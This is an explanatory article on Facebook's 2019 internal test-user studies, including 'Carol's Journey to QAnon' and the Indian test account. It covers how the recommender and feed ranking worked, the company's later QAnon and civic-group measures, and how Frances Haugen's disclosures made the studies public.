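# Facebook's internal test-account studies, including "Carol's Journey to QAnon"

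## How Facebook recommended content before the 2019 tests

In 2019, Facebook researchers created accounts for three fictional users, one in India and two in the United States, and recorded what the site showed them. The best-known report from this work, "Carol's Journey to QAnon", follows a fictional conservative American named Carol Smith. It became public in October 2021 through internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had disclosed.

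QAnon is a conspiracy theory that Donald Trump was fighting a secret ring of powerful child abusers. It grew out of posts that an anonymous user signing as "Q" began making on the message board 4chan in October 2017.

Facebook employed integrity researchers to measure and reduce misinformation, hate and other abuses on its products. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) traces this work to 2017, when the company placed new "Integrity Teams" across its departments and told them to fight fake news, spam, clickbait and inauthentic users. The teams could propose changes, but any significant new ranking measure needed the consent of the public policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments as well as the engineering managers.

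### From a first like to a full feed

A Facebook page belongs to a public figure, company, publication or cause, and anyone can follow it. A group is a forum whose members post to one another. Groups can be open to all, private, or secret (hidden from outsiders). Facebook called groups about politics or social issues "civic groups". The News Feed is the scroll of posts that users see when they open the app. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the News Feed accounted for most of the time that nearly three billion people spent on the platform.

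Facebook's recommendation system is software that predicts what a user will engage with and suggests pages, groups, videos or posts the user has not chosen to follow. If a new account has no friends yet and follows only a news channel and two politicians, the system has little else to base its suggestions on. *Recommending items to more than a billion people*, a 2015 post by Facebook's engineers, describes the method behind the suggestions, collaborative filtering, which assumes that the best recommendations come from people with similar tastes.

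The software gives every user *u* a list of numbers, *x*, and every page or group *i* another list, *y*. It adjusts both until the product *x · y* is close to the interest users have already shown by liking a page or joining a group. Then it computes the same product for pages and groups the user has never seen and suggests those with the highest results. The calculation does not require any information about what a page is about. If many people who like a news channel also like a page that promotes a conspiracy theory, the conspiracy page will score well for an account that has liked only the news channel.

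The engineers filtered candidates by quality, but the simplest version of their threshold, more than 100 likes or members, measured popularity. They acknowledged that the signals were limited, because users seldom unlike a page or leave a group, and someone who does leave may only have tired of the updates. So the engineers had to create negative examples by sampling items that a user had never interacted with. Because a new account has only three or four likes, each one affects its recommendations much more than it would for a long-standing user with years of varied likes.

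Once the account joins a suggested group, a second piece of software, News Feed ranking, orders the posts it sees. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?*, explain that the system first collects recent posts, typically more than a thousand, from the friends, groups and pages a person is connected to. It runs integrity checks on each post. A lightweight model then cuts the pool to about 500, larger models score those for the individual user, and a last pass mixes the types of content so that one video does not follow another. For an account without friends, the whole pool comes from pages and groups, so every suggestion it accepts changes which posts are available to rank.

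A user's reactions to recommendations influence what Facebook recommends next. The engineers' 2015 account already described viewing a page, or liking and commenting on posts in a group, as signals for the recommender. *Facebook Groups Feed AI system*, a more recent description from Facebook's parent company, Meta, still lists the number of groups in which a person has been active among the signals for whether that person will join another. A new account that follows conservative pages, joins a suggested group and comments there has thus given the system three signals about its user's interests, the last two in response to the system's own suggestions.

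Facebook calculates suggestions and feed rankings separately, but users see both on the same screen. According to Meta's *Facebook Suggested Groups AI system*, group suggestions appear mainly while people scroll through their feeds. Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued ‘Groups,’ Now Plans Overhaul*, describes how administrators could send thousands of invitations a day, and how Facebook also placed previews of a group's posts in the feeds of people who had been invited but had not yet joined. Reshares also brought in material from sources a user had never followed. Recommendations and the feed have since become less separate. Meta (2023) reported that AI recommendations from accounts people do not follow made up more than 20 percent of feed content.

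The engineers' account predates the 2019 tests by four years, and Lada and colleagues wrote two years after them, so both are a better guide to the system's general outline in 2019 than to its exact numbers. In April 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced a redesign around groups, which he called the new "heart of the app". Groups gained a more prominent place in both the feed and the recommendation systems. Horwitz writes that Zuckerberg told the Wall Street Journal the company had spent six months making sure its algorithms would not promote groups with dubious medical advice or unfounded conspiracies.

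### The points behind the feed

Facebook rebuilt its feed ranking in 2018 around a new goal, Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI). Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that ranking would favour posts that spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people. Zuckerberg presented the change as a way to improve well-being, because research had suggested that passive viewing was worse for people than contact with friends. Hagey and Horwitz found a second motive in the internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

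MSI gave each kind of interaction a number of points. At launch a like earned 1 point, and an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned 5. A comment earned 15, according to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, and a comment or reshare with a photo, video or link earned 30. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, adds that a text comment could also earn 30, as much as thirty likes, if it was "significant", which meant it had at least five distinct words or so. Reports differ on whether an RSVP to an event earned 5, 15 or 30.

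Facebook developed the weights in little more than a month at the end of 2017. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, and combined the answers with experiments on how likes and comments affected people's later posting. Respondents cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Facebook therefore multiplied the points by a factor for closeness, which was 0.5 for two members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

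Without the adjustment for closeness, a post with 100 likes scores 100. A post with 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 10 short comments scores 20 + 50 + 150 = 220, despite having only 40 interactions. Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction twice, which would lower the second post's score.

| Weight of an angry reaction | Likes | Angry reactions | Comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
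| 5 (launch, 2018) | 20 | 50 | 150 | 220 |
| 1.5 (January 2020) | 20 | 15 | 150 | 185 |
| 0 (September 2020) | 20 | 0 | 150 | 170 |

Even with anger reactions worth zero points, the quarrelsome post stays well ahead of the popular one because most of its score came from comments. If its ten comments had been longer ones worth 30 points each, it would have started at 370 points. The anger emoji has received disproportionate attention. Merrill and Oremus (2021) made it famous in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that every new reaction, including "love", had received five points. Merrill and Oremus do report this, along with an intermediate step in 2018, when all reactions fell to 4 points.

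To rank a feed, the software had to estimate these points in advance for each viewer. In simplified form, it multiplied the probability of each action by its weight and added the results. A post that a user had a 20 percent chance of liking and a 1 percent chance of commenting on scored 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. A post with a 5 percent chance of a like, a 3 percent chance of an angry reaction and a 3 percent chance of a comment scored 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.65, so it ranked higher. The real score used many more inputs, and Facebook has mentioned over 10,000 signals. In 2019 one of its data scientists discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, so halving the score of a harmful post, a standard penalty, could leave it at the top of the feed.

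Facebook's ranking system gave angry and friendly replies the same number of points. A December 2019 report by a Facebook researcher, reviewed by CBS News, noted that people who commented to complain about a post did not know the system would count the comment as interest and show them more posts like it. Publishers and politicians understood the incentive sooner. One Polish party told Facebook that the ranking change had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative. When Facebook eventually set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before.

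MSI points, which CBS News covered in the same article as the test accounts, governed the order of posts in the feed. They do not by themselves explain why the site would suggest a QAnon group to someone who had never heard of QAnon. Those suggestions came from the recommender, which used data on who else had joined. The points affected suggestions indirectly. They helped determine which posts from a newly joined group a user would see and perhaps answer, and those answers were then used in the next round of suggestions.

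In April 2018, Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing its number of daily Android users in India, Metz reports, and a later internal note proposed making up the loss with more recommended video in the feed. By the end of September 2018, Facebook was running a mixture of MSI and video in 11 countries. An Indian feed in 2019 may therefore have depended less on MSI points, and more on direct recommendation, than an American one.

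### What Facebook had already heard

Three years before the tests, Facebook had evidence that its recommendations were leading users to extremist groups. Horwitz and Seetharaman first reported this in the Wall Street Journal in May 2020, after obtaining a 2016 presentation credited to Monica Lee, a sociologist and researcher at the company. Lee had looked at large German political groups and found extremist content thriving in more than a third of them. Most of these groups were private or secret, and a small set of hyperactive users had an outsized influence. According to the presentation, "our recommendation systems grow the problem", and "64% of all extremist group joins" were due to Facebook's own recommendation tools, chiefly two features called "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

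The 64 percent figure comes from research on German politics, though the quoted sentence doesn't name a country and people often apply it to Facebook as a whole. Other employees told the Journal that the problems were not unique to Germany or to groups, but this is testimony rather than a second measurement. The figure is the share of joins to extremist groups that came from Facebook's recommendation tools, not a share of users, so it doesn't show how many people joined such groups or how many of them would have found one unaided. The Journal's report also gives no comparable figure for ordinary groups. If the same tools produced 60 percent of joins to gardening groups, Facebook was recommending extremist groups about as effectively as it recommended everything else. That would still be a serious finding, but it wouldn't show a special pull towards extremism.

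Facebook declined to tell the Journal how it had dealt with the problem. A spokeswoman said the company had "learned a lot since 2016", and Horwitz later reported that the company said it had fixed the recommendations.

In 2017, BuzzFeed reporter Ryan Broderick and his colleague Luke Bailey made a new Facebook profile. Broderick spent a week liking conservative pages by hand, and then every page that Facebook recommended. As he recalled in Garbage Day's *We were the unpaid janitors of a bloated tech monopoly*, the feed went from normal Republican material to posts from the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones within the week. Facebook responded, "This isn't an experiment; it's a stunt," and added that people did not set up or use Facebook like that and that it was misleading to suggest otherwise.

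The objection has some force, because hardly anyone likes every page Facebook suggests, and a profile that does will move through the recommendations faster than a person would. But the stunt showed that Facebook's suggestions alone could lead a profile from mainstream party pages to Jones.

### Why a company with full logs would invent a user

Two years later Facebook's researchers used much the same method. They used the term "test user" for an account that a researcher runs under an invented identity to record what the platform shows it. The subtitle of the Carol Smith report, which Vice's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon* printed in full, begins "A Test User Study".

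Facebook had records of what billions of real people saw and clicked, and only a company with such records could have calculated a figure like Lee's. But a real person's feed reflects years of friendships, likes and idle clicks, and it is hard to tell from the logs how much of it the person went looking for. A test account starts with no history, and the researcher knows every action it has taken since, so it is easier to find out why a QAnon group appears among its suggestions.

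Logs also reveal little about the content of posts that nobody has labelled. They record which posts a user saw, but they show that one was a war photograph with a false caption only if a classifier or moderator caught it. A person scrolling through the feed can read the caption, in the local language if necessary, and notice what it is like to see forty such posts in a row.

The drawback of a test account is that the researcher has to decide which pages the invented person starts with, which suggestions she accepts, and whether she ever looks for anything herself. Facebook had attacked those same choices in Broderick's case.

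## The three test accounts of 2019: India, Carol Smith and Karen Jones

Facebook's researchers ran the Indian test first, in February 2019, and then created two American accounts, one for a conservative named Carol Smith and one for a liberal named Karen Jones. In *Continued Interview of: Frances Haugen* (2021), a transcript from the House committee that investigated the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, Haugen confirmed that she had supplied the Carol Smith study and credited all three studies to the same data scientist. Her lawyers gave reporters copies with the authors' names redacted, so those copies can't be used to confirm the authorship. The reporters variously attribute the Indian account to one employee, two employees or a research team.

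### India, February 2019

BusinessWorld's *In just 21 days, Facebook led new user to gore, fake news*, a Bloomberg story, gives the fullest account of the Indian study. A research team created the account on 4 February 2019, during a trip to India. Its fictional owner was a 21-year-old woman from Hyderabad living in Jaipur. The account followed only pages and groups that Facebook recommended or that were found through those recommendations. The resulting 46-page note was titled "An Indian Test User's Descent into a Sea of Polarizing, Nationalistic Messages".

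The New York Times placed the woman in Kerala, at the southern end of the country, but Jaipur is almost certainly right. Bloomberg's description is more specific, and a Washington Post story, republished by News India Times as *How Facebook neglected the rest of the world*, calls her a resident of North India. That fits Jaipur but not Kerala. The feed also had many posts in Hindi, the main language of Jaipur, whereas most people in Kerala speak Malayalam.

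In the first week, the woman's account showed her little. The researchers wrote that Facebook is a "pretty empty place" without friends, and only the Watch and Live tabs, which offer recorded and live video, suggested anything to look at. Watch seemed to recommend "a bunch of softcore porn", they wrote, adding a frowning emoticon. The woman had not yet followed anything, so these videos were Facebook's default offering to a new account.

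On 11 February she began to explore what Facebook recommended, including posts that were popular across the site. She started with BBC News India and the official page of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party of Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Haugen told the committee that the invented user was interested in BJP topics, which makes it sound as if the researcher had chosen the party beforehand. According to Bloomberg, she came across the page while exploring Facebook's suggestions. Either way, following the governing party gave the system a political signal, so The Washington Post slightly overstated the case when it said that the account later flooded with propaganda "without any direction from the user".

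Three days later, on 14 February, an attack at Pulwama in Kashmir killed 40 Indian security personnel, and the Indian government blamed a Pakistani terrorist group. The feed soon filled with hatred of Pakistan and Muslims, much of it extremely graphic. *Facebook has struggled to curb divisive content in India* (Saaliq and Pathi, 2021) describes a picture of a man holding another man's bloodied head, with a Pakistani flag over it. Another image showed preparations to burn a group of Pakistanis. A photograph of bodies on stretchers was captioned "These are pakistani dogs", and a doctored picture purported to show a newly married soldier who had died in the attack.

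After India retaliated with air strikes on 26 February, the test user saw false news about the strikes as well as gore. A feature called "Popular Across Facebook" showed a fake image of a napalm bomb, taken from a video game, that one of Facebook's fact-checking partners debunked. A group called "Laughing and things that make you laugh", whose name gave newcomers no hint of war news, posted as "Hot News" that a bomb in Pakistan had killed 300 terrorists. The recommendation system worked mainly from who joined a group, so a joke group that turned to war rumours could keep gaining members through the same suggestions as before.

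The researcher wrote of seeing "more images of dead people in the past three weeks" than in their entire life, and called the experience an "integrity nightmare". According to CBS News, the researcher also wrote that the graphic material came through "recommended groups, pages, videos, and posts".

The "three weeks" probably run from 11 February, when the exploring began, rather than from 4 February, when the researcher created the account. Three weeks from 4 February is 25 February, a day before the air strikes, yet the feed contained faked pictures of them. One exultant post read, "After 12 days, 12 planes attacked Pakistan". Twelve days after the Pulwama attack is 26 February, so the researcher must have kept the account running for more than three weeks after creating it. If the count starts on 11 February, the test would have ended around 4 March, leaving about a week for false reports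 of the strikes to accumulate. The author may also have been rounding.

The test's timing was also a weakness. The user had been exploring for only three days when the attack happened, so the researcher had almost nothing to compare the later feed with. A woman who joined the same groups in a quiet month might have seen dull party publicity, or anti-Muslim posts with fewer images of corpses. The researcher conceded that the weeks were not typical, but argued that they showed how "unmoderated" content "could totally take over" during "a major crisis event". This is narrower than the claims in most of the 2021 headlines, and the evidence supports it better.

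Real users in India were seeing similar posts. A Kashmiri student in northern India told the Washington Post that his Facebook page filled with hateful messages in the same period, including one that said Kashmiris were "traitors who deserved to be shot". Some of his classmates used such posts as their WhatsApp profile pictures. His experience suggests that the test feed wasn't just an artefact of an unusual account. It doesn't show that recommendations were to blame, though, since at least one of the posts he saw came from a fellow student. The test account had no friends, so its feed is better evidence of Facebook's own role.

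The author also reported "blind spots", especially in "local language content", and hoped the findings would start a discussion about users who "differ significantly" from the typical American user. Facebook's software for detecting abuse had obvious gaps in Hindi. The company told the Washington Post that it had introduced a Hindi classifier for hate speech (a program that labels posts automatically) in 2018, but it added one for violence and incitement only in 2021. Even the 2018 date is contradicted by an internal document, according to which Facebook had not developed algorithms able to detect hate speech in Hindi or Bengali. Perhaps a classifier existed but caught very little. Language can't be the whole explanation, because a photograph of a severed head can be recognized without knowing Hindi.

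At the end of the note, the author asked whether Facebook had "an extra responsibility for preventing integrity harms that result from recommended content", but left the question open. (Saaliq and Pathi quote it as beginning "Should we", Bloomberg as "Could we".) This is a more specific question than whether Facebook should police everything its users post. A friend who shares a gory picture has chosen to send it, but nobody the test user knew had sent her anything. She had found every page and group through Facebook's suggestions.

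### Carol Smith, summer 2019

Carol Smith was a 41-year-old conservative from North Carolina. Unlike the Indian user, she began with some interests. The researcher wrote that the account "set out to follow conservative political news and humor content generally". The first pages she followed included the official pages of Fox News, Donald Trump and Melania Trump. The study described them as "verified/high quality conservative pages", as quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, a summary of the complaints that Haugen filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

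Haugen told the committee that the tests began from "relatively centrist interests". That description is generous for a test user who started with Fox News and the Trumps, but a major television channel and a sitting president were mainstream, and none of her starting interests involved conspiracy theories.

"Within just one day," the researcher wrote in a passage that Vice quoted, "Page recommendations had already devolved toward polarizing content." The recommendations included conspiracy pages after two days and QAnon in less than a week. "Polarizing" is the researcher's own judgement, and the researcher might have applied it to a page that merely ridiculed Democrats. The later findings are firmer because a conspiracy page is easier to recognise.

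Reports disagree about when Facebook first recommended QAnon content. The Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), reported that the suggestions included a QAnon-linked group on day two. In the passage that the Daily Dot quoted from the study, conspiracy recommendations came "after only 2 days", but "it took <1 week to get a QAnon recommendation". According to page 15 of the study, which the committee's investigator read from, Facebook made an explicit QAnon recommendation in under a week and had recommended "implicit QAnon content" before that. The group in the AP story therefore probably dealt with QAnon's themes without using its name, and "under a week" is the safe figure for explicit QAnon recommendations.

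These early findings concern the pages and groups that Facebook suggested. CBS News' *Internal Facebook documents detail how misinformation spreads to users* reports the researcher's remarks on the News Feed in the second and third weeks. By the second week, most of the feed was misleading or false. The researcher described the third week's feed as "an intensifying mix of misinformation, misleading and recycled content, polarizing memes" and conspiracy posts, with some engagement bait (posts that beg for likes or comments) in between.

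### Did Carol accept everything?

Haugen told the committee that the method was to click on "whatever Facebook gives you" by opening the content, following the pages and joining the groups. The AP, however, reported that Carol did not join the QAnon-linked group, because the researcher had imagined her as someone not drawn to conspiracy theories.

CBS News wrote that all three accounts "engaged exclusively with content recommended by Facebook's algorithms". Apart from the pages Carol began with, this is compatible with the AP's version, since a user can accept only Facebook's suggestions without accepting all of them. Haugen's description is harder to reconcile with Carol declining some suggestions. But Haugen was summarizing several studies more than two years after Carol's account began, while the AP was describing this one. The AP's version is more credible on this point, and it means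 that the researcher was making choices in character.

If Haugen's description were exact, Facebook's complaint about Broderick's profile would apply to Carol too. The complaint is much weaker if Carol turned QAnon down. In that case, Facebook suggested QAnon to her because of milder pages and groups that a conservative woman might plausibly have followed, and the explicit recommendation later in the week can't have been a response to her joining the earlier group.

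The title "Carol's Journey to QAnon" is also a little misleading. Facebook recommended QAnon groups to the Carol account, but the account didn't join them. The test recorded what Facebook recommended and could not have measured a change of belief, because Carol was not a real person.

Carol's feed in the weeks after that depended more on the researcher, who decided which groups and pages the account accepted. A more cautious researcher would have given Carol a cleaner feed by week three, but the first day's suggestions would have been the same because the account had not yet accepted anything that could influence them.

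### The groups behind the suggestions

Unlike Broderick, who could see only what any user sees, a Facebook employee could look up the history of a suggested page or group, and the Carol study includes some of these results. Haugen read parts of them to the committee. Several of the suggested pages and groups had shared problematic content, and there were other signs of low quality, such as many deletions by Facebook's staff and overlapping administrators. Some of the administrators had already lost other groups for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", Facebook's term for networks of accounts that work together while misleading people about who they are.

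Haugen took the overlapping administrators as proof of a coordinated movement. The overlap alone is weak evidence, because an ordinary publisher may also run a dozen pages with the same staff. The earlier removals are much stronger evidence, because they mean Facebook had punished some of these administrators for abuse and was still recommending their groups to a new user. This finding also depends less than the others on whether Carol behaved like a real person, since her behavior had no effect on the administrators' records.

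Haugen also pointed out that "Groups You Should Join", the feature that figured in Lee's German research, very quickly filled up completely with political and right-leaning groups. She explained this with a standard distinction in recommender design. A system *exploits* when it recommends more of what a person has already shown they like, and it *explores* when it recommends something else in case they like that too. She thought Facebook had pushed exploitation too far. Carol had shown an interest in conservative politics, but a woman of 41 might also have wanted a gardening group or one for local parents, and the system could have tested this by offering her a few.

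### Karen Jones

Karen Jones was Carol's liberal counterpart, and news organisations have quoted much less from her study. Haugen recalled only that its title was something about going down the rabbit hole, and could not say whether it came before or after Carol's. Within days, CBS News reported, Karen was seeing "Moscow Mitch" memes. Critics gave Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader of the Senate, that nickname after he blocked bills meant to protect American elections from foreign interference. It caught on in late July 2019, so the account was probably active then or soon afterwards. Facebook also showed Karen lewd anti-Trump material.

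| | India | Carol Smith | Karen Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented user | Woman of 21 in Jaipur | Conservative woman of 41 in North Carolina | Liberal American |
| Interests at the start | None | Fox News, Donald and Melania Trump | Centre-left politics |
| Early suggestions | Soft-core pornography | Polarizing pages within a day | "Moscow Mitch" memes within days |
| Most serious material reported | Beheadings, hate speech, faked war pictures | QAnon and other conspiracy theories | Lewd attacks on Trump |

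Haugen told the committee that the studies "all found the same pattern", in which an account with moderate interests moves very quickly towards extremist content. The published findings for Karen don't support this. Her suggestions became more partisan and coarser, while Carol's led to QAnon. "Moscow Mitch" is an insult, but it refers to something McConnell had really done, and a crude picture of Trump is neither a conspiracy theory nor a call to violence.

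The gap between Carol's and Karen's recommendations may reflect the content available to recommend. Facebook's software recommended what similar users liked, and by 2019 QAnon had a following among Trump's supporters that no liberal conspiracy theory could match. With one account on each side, the gap may also be partly due to chance. It therefore doesn't establish that the software treated conservatives worse.

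The Indian feed changed faster and more violently than either American feed, and the obvious cause was the fighting with Pakistan. Nothing comparable happened during the American tests. Carol's feed is therefore better evidence that recommendations can deteriorate without a crisis, though the Indian feed better shows how bad they can get during one.

Haugen told the committee that another Facebook team, Strategic Response, used the method to look into rumours that people who showed an interest in healthy eating were getting content about anorexia.

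## What Facebook did with the findings, and how they became public

CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation* dates the report on Carol Smith to July 2019. Facebook did not begin removing QAnon groups on a large scale until thirteen months later, in August 2020.

### Removing QAnon

Under the August policy, Facebook banned about a third of QAnon groups for promoting violence. It let most of the others stay but showed their posts less often in the News Feed. Reuters' *Facebook bans all QAnon groups as dangerous amid surging misinformation* (2020) reported that on 6 October the company classified the whole movement as dangerous. It began removing every group, page and Instagram account that claimed to represent QAnon, and its staff were to search for them instead of relying on users' reports. Facebook later told CBS News that it had taken down tens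 of thousands of QAnon pages, groups and accounts.

In a farewell letter, which Facebook employees call a "badge post", a member of the integrity staff complained about the delay. "We've known for over a year now", the employee wrote, that Facebook's recommendations could soon steer people towards conspiracy theories and conspiracy groups. The employee wrote that Facebook had hesitated to ban or filter groups like QAnon "until just last week", and that decision-makers had stifled promising measures, often because they feared how the public and policy stakeholders would react.

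CBS News dates this letter to August 2020, while Vice says the employee left in late 2020, so "just last week" could refer to either round of removals. August seems more likely, because CBS News reviewed the letter itself and Vice quoted it from Haugen's complaint. If so, the delay the employee complained about had not really ended, since most QAnon groups were still on the site.

### The limit on invitations

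QAnon spread on Facebook through its supporters' invitations as well as the site's recommendations. Vice quotes an internal report on "Harmful Non-Violating Narratives", Facebook's name for material that does damage without breaking a rule. According to the report, QAnon supporters sent group invitations in bulk to people they barely knew. One member sent more than 377,000 in less than five months, or about 2,500 a day.

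Before the November 2020 election, Facebook limited each user to 100 group invitations a day. Over five months, the limit would have held that member to about 15,000 invitations, 96 percent fewer. Facebook then withdrew the limit, a decision the report's author attributed to a "significant regression on Group growth".

Facebook had already banned QAnon groups by then, so the withdrawal mattered more for later movements. After the election, "Stop the Steal" groups, which claimed that Trump had won, grew rapidly, and Facebook's researchers described the company's response as "piecemeal". It is unclear how many of the groups' members joined through mass invitations.

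In one of her disclosures, which Snopes (2021) quoted, Haugen accused Facebook of having "avoided or rolled back interventions" on groups because they reduced growth. The invitation limit is good evidence for this, because an employee wrote down the reason at the time. Facebook told CBS News that it had adjusted its election measures when signals on the platform and its discussions with law enforcement changed. That may be true of other measures, but it does not match the internal explanation for this one. Growth also counted in another case. In an April 2020 memo, a researcher reported that Zuckerberg did not want to pursue parts of a plan to reduce bad content in the feed "if there was material tradeoff" with engagement.

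### The promise to stop recommending civic groups

In October 2020 Zuckerberg told Congress under oath that Facebook had stopped recommending groups about politics or social issues. Facebook repeated the promise on 11 January 2021, five days after the attack on the Capitol. The Markup, an investigative newsroom, could check it because it paid a nationwide panel of Facebook users to share data from their accounts automatically. On 19 January it reported that, of the 100 groups Facebook had recommended most often to more than 1,900 panelists in December, 12 were political.

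| Panelists | Number | Political groups among the 100 most recommended | Most recommended political group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | 508 | Almost a quarter | Tucker Carlson Fox News (19.9% of them) |
| Biden voters | 1,214 | 15 | Steve Schmidt fan club (8.1%) |
| Non-voters | 115 | 0 | None |
| All panelists | Over 1,900 | 12 | Kayleigh McEnany Fan Club (7.0%) |

Five of the top ten groups Facebook suggested to Trump voters were political. It suggested "Candace Owens for POTUS, 2024" to 19 percent of them. On 30 December, an administrator of that group had posted an event called "#StormTheCapitol", telling the group's 58,000 members to come to Washington on 6 January.

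The panel was older, whiter and better educated than the US population, and it had too few Trump voters, so its percentages don't reliably describe American users in general. But Facebook had promised not to recommend any civic groups, and even an unrepresentative panel can show that it was recommending some.

Unlike Carol and the Indian test user, these panelists were real people with friends. Yet when Facebook recommended a political group, Trump voters had a friend in it only 1.4 percent of the time, and Biden voters 2.4 percent. The test accounts' lack of friends may therefore have distorted their political group suggestions less than one would expect.

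Facebook began investigating on the day the article appeared. The Markup later used internal documents that Haugen had given to Congress to reconstruct what had gone wrong. Facebook kept a list of civic groups that its recommendation system had to leave out. A filter selected groups for the list based on what their members had posted or viewed in the last seven days. A group that went a week without political content came off the list, even if it had a plainly political name such as "Candace Owens for POTUS, 2024".

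Facebook updated in real time its list of political groups not to recommend, but servers and users' devices stored copies of the recommendations, and some of these refreshed only every 24 to 48 hours. If a politician's fan club posted only about nonpolitical topics for a week, Facebook could recommend it again on the eighth day. If members went back to politics on the ninth, the group returned to the list at once, but some users could keep seeing the old recommendation until the eleventh. Employees measured a "12% churn" in the list, and this turnover accounted for almost 90 percent of the times users saw a political group recommended.

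By 25 January an employee had declared the problem "mitigated". In February Facebook blamed "technical issues" in its response to Senator Ed Markey, who had demanded an explanation. This fits the stored copies. The seven-day rule was a decision about what to count as political, and a rule that also used a group's name would have kept many of these groups on the list permanently.

Recommendations for political groups virtually disappeared for a while, in both The Markup's data and Facebook's own, but then returned. Between February and June 2021, just under a third of The Markup's panel, which by then had 2,315 people, received at least one. According to The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021), Facebook replied that these groups made up only 0.2 percent of all groups recommended to the panel.

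Both figures can be right. If 0.2 percent of recommendations are political, a user who sees 200 recommendations has a 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ chance, or about 33 percent, of seeing at least one political group. Facebook's figure measures how well its filter worked overall, but The Markup's is the better measure of how many people saw political groups that the filter missed.

### Haugen's disclosures

Haugen left Facebook in May 2021. She had copied the documents by photographing them one at a time, according to Cadwalladr (2026) in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’*. Pascual (2026), in *We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents*, puts the number of documents she took at 21,000, whereas Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, count more than 1,300. The larger number is probably a count of photographs, most of them showing part of a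 longer document.

The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on the material in September 2021. Haugen's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit, filed at least eight complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. Hendrix (2021) published a combined copy of the complaints in *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*. Haugen revealed her identity on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on 3 October, CBS News published the complaints the next day, and she testified to the Senate on 5 October.

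Haugen's lawyers used the Carol study in a complaint about the 2020 election and the attack on the Capitol, to argue that Facebook's algorithm "can veer people interested in conservative topics into radical or polarizing ideas". Their legal claim was that Facebook had misled investors through false statements and omissions. To support it, they needed evidence that Facebook knew of a risk it was playing down, but they did not have to show that Carol was a typical user. A report by Facebook's own researcher is good evidence of that knowledge, but much weaker evidence that Facebook's recommendations helped cause the attack on the Capitol, which took place eighteen months after the study.

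Facebook responded that it did "expressly disclose to investors" the risks of misinformation and extremism. It called the idea that the attack would not have happened without Facebook "absurd". The SEC would not tell CBS News whether it was investigating.

Congress received redacted copies of the internal documents, and a consortium of 17 American news organisations obtained them. Their stories, published around 25 October, brought the Indian study to a wide audience and gave much more detail about Carol.

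### Whether the complete notes are available

Two public archives hold parts of the Haugen material, but it is unclear whether either contains the complete Carol or India note. Gizmodo began releasing documents in April 2022, after a committee of outside experts helped review and redact them. By June 2023 it had logged 180 documents, a small part of the whole. The log lists neither note by title, but it includes two files of enclosures on the "Insurrection", redacted for Congress. These might contain the Carol study, because the complaint on that subject quotes it.

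Harvard's FBarchive is larger. According to GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive*, Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab received about 20,000 images and more than 800 documents from an anonymous sender in November 2021. The lab opened a searchable archive to the public on 18 October 2023. Anyone can search it for the notes with a free account, though it is unconfirmed whether the archive includes them.

The public can certainly read the excerpts in the complaints, in Haugen's interview with the House committee and in the press. Those excerpts leave open important questions about method, such as exactly which suggestions Carol accepted. Other parts of this history are easier to check, because Gizmodo's list includes the report on "Harmful Non-Violating Narratives" and two internal write-ups of the civic-groups failure.

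### Facebook's replies

Facebook told CBS News that the Carol report was "a study of one hypothetical user" and "a perfect example of research the company does to improve our systems". It said the report had "helped inform our decision to remove QAnon from the platform".

Facebook responded similarly about India. According to BusinessWorld, a spokeswoman called the study an "exploratory effort of one hypothetical test account" that had "inspired deeper, more rigorous analysis" of the recommendation systems and contributed to product changes. Cobrapost's *Findings on hate speech, misinformation in India led to deeper analysis* (2021) has a fuller version of the reply, in which Facebook said the later research had led it to stop recommending two things, civic and political groups and "borderline" content that comes close to breaking its rules. Separately, the company told Saaliq and Pathi that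 it had strengthened its hate-speech classifiers to include four Indian languages.

Each study followed one invented user, but Facebook was better placed than anyone to find out whether that user's experience was unusual. It could have repeated the test with a hundred accounts like Carol's, or looked up real accounts that had started with the same pages.

Facebook did some further analysis. Gizmodo's list includes a document on Drebbel, an internal system for measuring "digital rabbitholes", though its title does not connect it to either test. The employee who attacked the delay over QAnon in a farewell letter also gave evidence of the product changes, praising the Recommendations Integrity team in the same letter for "impressive strides" in cleaning up the recommendations.

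The civic-group change is a less convincing example. Facebook promised the change twenty months after the Indian test, as one of its emergency measures for an American election, then broke that promise within weeks and again the following spring. The Indian study may have been one of several influences, but no published document shows how much it mattered.

The claim about languages is largely correct, but most of the work came late. A Meta source said in The Core's *What Meta (formerly Facebook) Knew About India* that Facebook added a Bengali hate-speech classifier only in 2020, two years after the Hindi one. Bengali and Hindi classifiers for violence and incitement came in early 2021, after those for Tamil and Urdu. India has 22 officially recognised languages, and according to a 2021 planning document, Facebook still had no hate-speech classifier for Assamese, although the state of Assam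 was about to hold elections.

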